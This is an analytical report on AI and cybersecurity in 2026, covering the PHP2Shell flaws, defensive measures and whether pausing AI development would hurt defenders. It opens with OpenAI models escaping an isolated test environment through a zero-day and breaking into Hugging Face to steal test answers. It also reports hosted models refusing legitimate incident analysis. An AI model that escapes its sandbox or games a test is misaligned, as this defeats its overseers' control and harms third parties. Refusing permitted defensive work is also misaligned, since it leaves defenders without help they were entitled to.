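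Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, the exploit-building test, with their safeguards reduced. The test environment was isolated except for one program that fetched software packages. The models found a zero-day in that program and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

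This is one of the best-documented attacks by a frontier model, although no criminal or government was involved. Both companies have described it, and OpenAI did so against its own interest.

Hugging Face detected the attack with monitoring software that uses a language model to pick out real signals from everyday noise. OpenAI's security team also noticed unusual activity on its side. Hugging Face then fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend delayed its response.

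#### When a frontier model refuses

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruder had done. It first sent them to frontier models through their makers' commercial services. The services' safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026), citing a later Hugging Face report, names Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work.

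Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the records left the company.

So a company can have access to frontier models and still be unable to use them in an emergency. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, though it says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this recommendation because open models are central to its business. But OpenAI, which has no such interest, confirms that Hugging Face was already investigating with open-source models when the two companies made contact.

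GLM-5.2, an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier, helped defenders respond to an attack by models at or beyond the frontier. This was possible partly because reading records of an attack is easier than carrying one out. Defenders began using GLM-5.2 only after Hugging Face had detected the intruder, which had already reached internal data. An attack aimed at destroying data could have done a lot of damage over the same weekend.

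AI companies have responded by giving vetted defenders models that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the incident. In August it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber (Help Net Security, *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*, 2026), along with two levels of access for security teams (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). Anthropic also relaxes its safeguards for vetted teams. This solves the problem for companies that apply in advance, but a small firm that has just discovered an intruder probably hasn't applied.

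### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP, an open-source programming language. On 21 October 2026 its developers released patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server.

#### From the first sign to a fix

The older of the two problems had been in PHP for 14 years, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A PHP developer saw the first signs of it in 2024 while fixing an outside audit's finding. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (The PHP Foundation, 2026) explains that the security team could imagine an attack but knew of no practical way to carry one out. Every fix the team considered had drawbacks, such as breaking third-party add-ons. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled repeatedly. The foundation calls the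 delay "a structural failure".

The work became urgent when researchers using AI found a way to take over servers. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 and reported the attack on 11 August. According to *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's account of the programme that arranged the audit, Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem, also on 11 August, and the security firm Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. The patch came out 71 days after Calif's report.

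In this case people had found the problem without AI, and a frontier model helped prove how serious it was. That fits the test results, in which frontier models had their biggest lead at exploiting flaws. Access to a frontier model was not enough by itself, though. The foundation had arranged a Mythos scan of PHP earlier in the year, but it does not credit that scan with any of the reports that led to the fix. Faster decisions might also have produced a patch in 2024.

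Three parties reported the same problem within two weeks. That is much more overlap than would be expected from the rediscovery rates measured among human bug hunters. At least two probably used OpenAI's models, so this may be another case of similar models finding similar flaws. It is also only one flaw, and it became famous partly because several people found it.

#### How the embargo broke

PHP's developers planned to prepare the patch in secret with close to 100 vendors and release it on 22 October, so that everyone could update at once. The plan came apart over six days:

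- On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, the seller of secured open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard found the same problem that night.
- On 17 October, Amazon recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaws. It couldn't tell whether the attempt would have worked on real systems, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026).
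- On 20 October, the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies spread after it deleted the original, as Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports. The developers moved the release forward by a day.
- On 21 October, Chainguard published corrected versions of PHP at 07:41 UTC, more than six hours before the official release.

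Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, gave three reasons for publishing early: the flaw was easy to find and exploit, much about it was already public, and other security firms had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that those firms had seen only people probing and trying to exploit the flaws. Barnes (2026) sides with Adermann in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, arguing that someone is always probing, so probing can't justify ending an embargo. The early release let attackers study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

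Chainguard's rediscovery, like Madhavapeddy's, shows that a rumour can be enough to find a secret flaw. Lorenc says the company used its own scaffold and a frontier model, with an instruction that amounted to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". He has a reason to stress how easy it was, since that was part of his defence. The case doesn't show whether a cheaper model would have succeeded.

#### What attackers achieved

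Precautions caused the first large disruption. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, and that Japanese banks and airlines suspended some services.

The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, briefly went offline. It was running older versions of PHP, and the official patches covered only version 8.2 and later. Mowshowitz quotes the Archive's founder, Brewster Kahle, as saying that staff used Claude to write fixes for the older versions and tested them with simulated attacks by models running on their own machines. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found at least 758,000 internet addresses with PHP versions that no longer receive patches.

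The network company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it and millions by the next day. Yet German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed by then. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the flaws were harder to exploit than expected.

Evidence of break-ins emerged the next week, though there were far fewer break-ins than attempts. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives figures from the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab and from Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity, who both ran decoy systems to attract attackers. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, adds figures from the security firms GreyNoise and Dream.

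| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Internet addresses running PHP | 5.1 million |
| Cloudflare | Attempts by 22 October | Millions |
| Delft lab | Attempts recorded by 26 October | More than 50,000 |
| Karimi | Successes against decoys set up to be easy targets | 35 |
| Dream | Firewalls broken into | 24 |
| GreyNoise | Successes seen by 29 October | At least 6 |

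Dream reports the most serious case, in which an attacker listed about 19,000 firewalls (devices that filter a network's traffic) and narrowed them down to 240 targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The attacker broke into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patch. On 22 of them, the attacker only left a way to return later. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and there the attacker also collected credentials and details of the internal network. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) puts the total at 25 servers.

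Dream found traces of Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi, so the attacker seems to have mixed a frontier company's product with models from Chinese companies. The traces don't show which model did which part of the work. Dream attributes the campaign to a Chinese group partly because the attacker used Chinese AI models, but that is weak evidence because people all over the world use them. Marcus Hutchins of Expel, another security firm, said the report seemed to describe a Chinese group known for attacking this kind of device.

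Early reports of break-ins can also be wrong. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, said on 23 October that an attack on a European government agency had involved the PHP flaws. Two days later it withdrew the statement because it couldn't confirm how the attacker got in.

*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 19 November that PHP had patched seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an earlier PHP2Shell fix was incomplete. None of these disclosures is evidence of an attack.

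Some people called the month "Black October", and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't answer that question, because millions of machines received patches or filters, or went offline for a day, at the same time, and nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded otherwise.

The episode also tested a prediction about open-weight models. Earlier in October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos for anyone to download in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considers comparable, had been available for over a month with little visible harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by this but admits he is nervous about it. A month is a short time, because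 an attacker who has quietly broken into a network may wait much longer before doing anything visible.

### Detecting and containing intruders

Case reports are poor evidence of how often ordinary defences work. A company that blocks an attack at its login page seldom publishes a report about it, and may never learn whether AI was involved. Case reports also omit intrusions that nobody detects. Studies that cover many accounts or many analysts provide better evidence on defences, though most of them predate the current AI models.

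Multi-factor authentication has the strongest record. Microsoft researchers found in 2023 that it reduced the risk of a break-in by about 99% across the business accounts they studied, and by nearly as much when the password had already leaked. Google reported in 2019 that a prompt on the owner's phone stopped 99% of mass phishing attacks but only 90% of targeted ones, while physical security keys stopped all attacks of both kinds. AI may let criminals send everyone the kind of message that used to be reserved for selected targets. That would make the 90% figure more relevant and favour security keys, because a key can't be used to log in to a fake site, however persuasive the message is.

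Multi-factor login would not have helped against PHP2Shell, because those attackers didn't need to log in. It probably would have helped little at Hugging Face either, because the stolen credentials included ones that programs use to connect to each other, with no person there to approve a phone prompt.

Network segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest, had mixed results in these cases. OpenAI's test environment had a single controlled connection to the outside, and its models got through by finding a zero-day in the program that ran the connection. The isolation slowed them down, since they used a lot of computing to escape. In Dream's case, the PHP flaw alone did not give the attacker full control of a firewall, so the attacker also needed a flaw in Linux. Extra layers make attacks harder, but a capable attacker can sometimes find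 a flaw in each one. The program that runs a connection between network segments is therefore a good candidate for formal verification.

Endpoint monitoring watches individual machines for unusual behaviour, such as a web server that suddenly starts reading password files. It can catch an attacker who uses a zero-day because it doesn't depend on knowing the flaw in advance. AI agents may be easier to notice than careful human intruders because they try so many things. The agent at Hugging Face carried out thousands of actions in a few days. But OpenAI had asked its models to solve a test, not to stay hidden, and an attacker could instruct an agent to work slowly.

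Monitoring produces more alerts than most security teams can read, and AI can help sort them. In a randomised trial that Microsoft published in 2024, experienced security analysts were 22% faster and 7% more accurate when they used an AI assistant that the company sells. A later study by Microsoft researchers found that companies that adopted the assistant resolved incidents about 30% faster, though the researchers warned that other differences between the companies might explain this. The assistant ran on GPT-4-generation models at the time. Models small enough to run on a desktop computer should now match those, so gains of this size probably don't require a frontier model.

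Defenders can also block attacks before a patch arrives by filtering traffic to a server. OpenAI, Wiz and Cloudflare prepared such protections for the PHP flaws before the announcement, and the Internet Archive strengthened its own filters during the attacks. A filter at a company like Cloudflare can cover many websites, including those whose owners are slow to patch. Researchers used frontier models to find the flaws and knew what the filters had to block, but the websites behind those filters needed no AI of their own.

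## Would a pause in AI development leave defenders helpless?

Security experts argued against a pause in AI development even before AI models could find serious flaws. In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. VentureBeat's *Cybersecurity experts argue that pausing GPT-4 development is pointless* reported a common objection, that a pause would restrict AI companies but leave criminals free to improve their attacks. Roger Thornton, who invests in security companies, told the website Assured (2023) that the "kind-hearted people" who supported a pause would end up behind. The objection deserves more attention now that models can write working exploits.

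### The argument and who makes it

The full argument has three premises:

1. Attackers' AI will keep improving during a pause.
2. Only frontier models will be good enough to defend against it.
3. A pause will keep frontier models from defenders.

If all three are true, defenders fall further behind the longer the pause lasts.

Few people state the whole argument, but many defend parts of it. Saxe comes closest, writing that stopping the spread of these capabilities "just clearly won't work" and that defenders should therefore have the best tools. But he is arguing against restrictions on who may use or download a model, and he doesn't discuss a halt in training. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that restrictions shorten the time defenders have to prepare before attackers make full use of frontier AI (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension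 Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. His argument is about national power and would apply even if AI were useless for cybersecurity.

### What a pause would actually stop

People use the word "pause" for policies that would affect defenders very differently.

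| Policy | Best model defenders can use | Best model attackers can get |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops training stronger models | Today's frontier | Rises no higher than today's frontier |
| Only some countries or firms stop | Today's frontier, until someone else releases a better model | Keeps improving |
| A government withdraws models already in use | An older or weaker model | Keeps improving |

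If AI training were halted, defenders could keep using existing models unless the policy also withdrew them. A company already searching its code with Claude Fable 5.2, for example, could continue. A halt in training alone would only deprive defenders of models that haven't been built yet.

Whether attackers' AI keeps improving during a pause depends on who joins it. Even if everyone joined, attackers would keep the models they already have. AISI points out that once developers publish a model's weights, they can't recall it, monitor its use or keep others from removing its safeguards. GLM-5.3, which Ament and colleagues used to turn Firefox fixes that hadn't yet shipped into exploits, would remain available for as long as anyone kept a copy.

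Only frontier models are good enough for some work, such as searching the Linux kernel, where OpenAI's October model did far better than its July one. Installing patches doesn't require them. Mosk found no sign that large firms without Mythos fell behind attackers, who didn't have it either.

### If only some developers pause

Suppose American companies stop training stronger models on 1 January 2027 while Chinese developers carry on at their past pace. Defenders have the best American model, and attackers have the best open-weight one. The defenders' lead lasts until open-weight models match the best American model.

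*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate of the lag. With that lag, closed models' lead would run out in July 2027. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months puts the date between May and August.

A newer test is consistent with these estimates. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three simulated networks with stronger security measures than AISI's earlier ones. Mythos 5 was a frontier closed model in June 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

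Some estimates of the lag are longer. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) estimate in *Beyond Glasswing* that open-weight models have in the past been about eight months behind frontier models. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that, by most assessments, China will match the American models of spring 2026 in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

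- Defenders have the leaders' best model on the first day. If the companies also gave them stronger unreleased models, the lead would be longer.
- Developers outside the pause don't speed up or slow down.
- Those developers publish their weights, and attackers can use a new model as soon as it comes out.

#### Whether defenders could finish fixing in time

A lead helps defenders only if they can find a flaw, fix it and install the patch before the lead runs out. The table shows the last day of the pause on which they could find a flaw and still install the patch in time. Its rows combine times from earlier examples, so they show the range of possibilities rather than describing real organisations.

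| Time to fix and install | Total days | Last day with a 6.5-month lead | Last day with a 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days to write the fix, 19 to release it, 7 to install it | 40 | Day 158 | Day 82 |
| 71 days to a release (as with PHP), 7 to install it | 78 | Day 120 | Day 44 |
| 71 days to a release, 90 to install it | 161 | Day 37 | Too late |
| 90 days to a release, 90 to install it | 180 | Day 18 | Too late |

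With a lead of six and a half months, a browser maker whose users update promptly could search for flaws for the first five months. An organisation that takes three months to install patches would benefit only from flaws found in the first few weeks. If it could install patches in a week, it would gain 83 days, more than it would gain if the lead grew from four months to six and a half.

Commey treats both times as random, since a capable open-weight model could appear sooner or later than expected. If the lead has no fixed end date, his formula simplifies to:

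chance that defenders finish first = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average time attackers need to get an adequate substitute, and D is the average time defenders need to put their protection in place. If A is 198 days, defenders who need 40 days on average finish first 83% of the time, and those who need 180 days do so 52% of the time. In one of Commey's own examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, so defenders have only a one in nine chance of finishing first, however long the developer keeps the model private.

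#### What defenders would lose

The deadlines in the table would be about the same without a pause. Open-weight models are on course to reach today's frontier in roughly six months, whether or not the frontier moves. Either way, defenders would have until then to fix the flaws that today's best models can find.

A partial pause would hurt defenders when the next stronger model arrives. Suppose that without a pause, American companies would release a much stronger model in July 2027 and open-weight developers would match it in January 2028. Defenders with early access would have six months to fix the flaws they found with it. If the American companies paused, the stronger open-weight model would still arrive in January, but attackers and defenders would get it on the same day. Defenders would lose their head start on each new set of flaws, but they would be far from helpless because they could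 download the stronger model too.

Defenders would be worse off if a government outside the pause built a stronger model and kept it for its own hackers, because nobody else could search for the flaws the model was finding. Defenders would still have the measures that work against unknown flaws, such as separating networks.

Followers might also slow down once the leaders stopped. Anthropic says China is close behind the US partly because of evasion of chip export controls and partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If the strongest models stopped improving, distillation could help followers catch up but would do little to help them get past that point. Anthropic has an interest in stressing distillation, because it sells the models that others copy. If Anthropic is right, the July estimate could still hold, but further advances would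 come later.

### If everyone pauses

A worldwide halt would also limit attackers' models. If it banned only models stronger than today's best, open-weight developers would catch up within months, and both sides would have equally good models. If it stopped all large training runs, open-weight models would stay at their current level, and defenders with access to closed models would keep their lead.

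Attackers and defenders could both still get better under either version of a pause, because people would keep improving scaffolds and could spend more on running the same model.

If models stopped improving, defenders would probably benefit over time, because each search with the same model would leave fewer flaws for the next one to find. Flaws that only a better model could find would stay hidden from both attackers and defenders. Programmers would keep adding new flaws, but software makers could search each new version with a model at least as good as any attacker's.

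#### Time to fix known flaws

The best security argument for a pause is that it gives people time to fix flaws they already know about. Even the sceptics VentureBeat quoted in 2023 conceded that a pause would give security teams a temporary reprieve to prepare, though those teams had less to do with the time then than they would now.

Open-source maintainers would need almost four years to clear November's backlog at the rate they were patching the flaws Anthropic reported in 2026, even if no more reports arrived. During a pause in training, people could still use existing models to find more flaws, so the backlog would keep growing without more people to check reports and write fixes.

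Ee and Kraprayoon make a similar point about restricting access to new models, which they compare to a pandemic lockdown. China contained Covid-19 for about two years, but many vulnerable elderly people were still unvaccinated when it lifted its restrictions, and a wave of deaths followed. Ee and Kraprayoon think defenders could waste a head start in the same way.

#### Cheating and theft

A worldwide pause protects defenders only while nearly everyone complies. A developer that secretly trained a stronger model could find flaws that nobody else could, and a government that used the model only for spying might escape notice for a long time.

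Stealing an existing model would do less harm than secretly training a better one. A thief who copied the best American model would immediately erase the defenders' lead but wouldn't move ahead of them, because both would have the same model. Under a pause, securing existing models therefore protects the defenders' lead, and detecting secret training prevents attackers from gaining one.

Fudan University describes Anthropic's idea of a pause as conditional on leading laboratories in several countries stopping together and outsiders verifying that they have. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that restrictions would be hard to maintain until the US, China and the main laboratories negotiated together.

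The argument that a pause hurts defenders also depends on the dangerous attackers being outside the frontier companies, but OpenAI's own models carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's untested forecast. If it is right, slower training would reduce one of the threats that defenders need better models to counter.

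### The June 2026 withdrawal

The nearest thing to a real test came on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available.

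Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Amazon and other companies had warned the government that the models were vulnerable.

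#### Who kept access

Some members of Project Glasswing kept the older Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* names Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos among them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, learned that it would not get the access it had been promised. Anthropic didn't explain how it chose who could keep the model.

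#### The security experts' letter

Two days after the order, more than a hundred security and technology executives, including people from Google, Adobe and Zoom, wrote to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director. They asked the government to lift the ban because it had "taken the best models away from defenders". In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a well-known security executive who led the letter, said the White House seemed alarmed by the ability to write a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is real, and that defenders need this ability too.

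The signatories know the work, and many of their companies presumably used the models, but they gave an opinion about harm to defenders without measuring it. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security firm Sublime Security, was less categorical. He told Bloomberg Government that Mythos shouldn't necessarily be restricted yet, but that stronger models might one day justify restrictions.

#### Restoration

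In late June the government let about 100 US organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls altogether, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

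#### Why it is a weak test of a pause

No published study has measured whether the withdrawal delayed patches or led to more break-ins. Mosk's data cover those weeks, but monthly averages can't isolate a 19-day period, and companies often disclose a flaw weeks after finding it.

Even a careful study might have found no effect, because 19 days is about as long as Mozilla typically took to ship a published fix. Defenders also still had GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and, in some cases, Mythos Preview. Ordinary customers lost less than the letter suggests, because Fable 5's safeguards already blocked so much security work that many users had complained.

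More importantly, the order took away models that defenders were using and let every developer, including Anthropic, go on training stronger ones, which is the opposite of what a halt in training would do. The order also came without notice, whereas governments could announce a pause months ahead so that companies could prepare.

The episode shows how quickly a company can lose a hosted model, especially if it is outside the United States or employs foreigners. That supports Hugging Face's advice to have a model ready that the company can run itself. By November one candidate was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to one of the two models the government had withdrawn in June. Attackers can use it too, so even if the order had stayed in force, it would not have kept this level of skill from foreign hackers for more than five months.

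### Proposals for pacing and access

#### Slowing down without stopping

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for slower progress. According to TechRadar, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman appeared to agree with Amodei. Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. China's foreign ministry called the proposal fearmongering.

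This plan differs from all three policies in the table. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. For defenders, pacing would be a milder partial pause. If American models improved half as fast while open-weight developers kept their current pace, a lead of six and a half months would last about 13 months instead of running out in July. Amodei wants to use the time mainly to make AI systems safer, so fixing old software would need its own plan and budget.

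David Bianco of Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, thinks a slowdown would hardly affect security. In *Should you care about an “AI slowdown?”*, Bianco (2026) argues that existing models already find more flaws than people can deal with, and that many companies would gain more from better scaffolds, an accurate list of their machines and tighter control of who can access what. He also writes that the newest models bring only incremental improvements in security work. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel found 948 flaws, which weakened that claim but not his point about basics, since finding flaws doesn't help a company that doesn't know which of its machines run Linux.

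#### Releasing models widely

Saxe wants companies to offer closed models widely, watch for abuse and respond quickly. He thinks serious attackers will avoid closed models because the companies can monitor and block their users. He also wants American labs to release stronger open-weight models, because he considers it riskier for Western computer systems to run on Chinese models than for attackers to get better American ones.

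He argues in part that skilled attackers can already get into any organisation they choose, so AI helps them less than it helps defenders. That may be true of the best hackers, but cheap AI could still make thousands of small firms worth attacking for the first time. The weaknesses he most wants fixed include exposed administration pages, missing multi-factor login and software with known flaws, none of which requires a frontier model to fix.

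Commey examines when withholding a model's weights is worthwhile. He concludes that restricting access gives skilled attackers an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. A spy agency might steal a model or buy access through an intermediary, while a volunteer maintainer goes without. But wide release also helps amateur attackers who had no substitute, and it can't be undone.

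He compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

- Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them.
- Giving selected defenders the model first and publishing it later was best in 31.3%.
- Keeping it under the company's control was best in 18.3%.
- Publishing it with minimal restrictions was best in 6.8%.

Commey chose illustrative inputs, so these shares aren't probabilities. With a narrower range of assumptions, company control was best in 7.7% of cases, and with a wider range it was best in 32.3%. Commey's model is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure, such as how fast defenders can turn access into protection, than for choosing a policy. It also starts with an AI model that already exists, so it applies more directly to withdrawing a model or restricting access than to halting training.

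#### Getting models to more defenders

Most proposals would keep some restrictions but give access to more defenders. In its open letter, OpenAI asks governments to speed up trusted-access programmes, especially for the suppliers of critical infrastructure, and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments hands-on help. CSIS also supports trusted access, but only if it comes with quick decisions about which flaws matter and an effective way to fix them. It wants Congress to pay for work in open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities.

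CSIS also backs a 30-day government review of new frontier models before their release. Defenders would lose about 15% of a six-and-a-half-month lead if they had to wait for the review and open-weight developers didn't. Letting vetted defenders use the models during the review would avoid most of that loss.

Ee and Kraprayoon have the most detailed plan. They would start with essential services such as power and water, and with companies whose products protect many customers at once, such as cloud providers. National laboratories would build copies of industrial control systems for testing AI tools safely. ARPA-H, the health agency that helped run the AI Cyber Challenge, is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals, and one of its teams is building simulated hospitals for testing. Engineers would then work inside hospitals and utilities to install the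 tools, because these organisations can't afford to hire their own.
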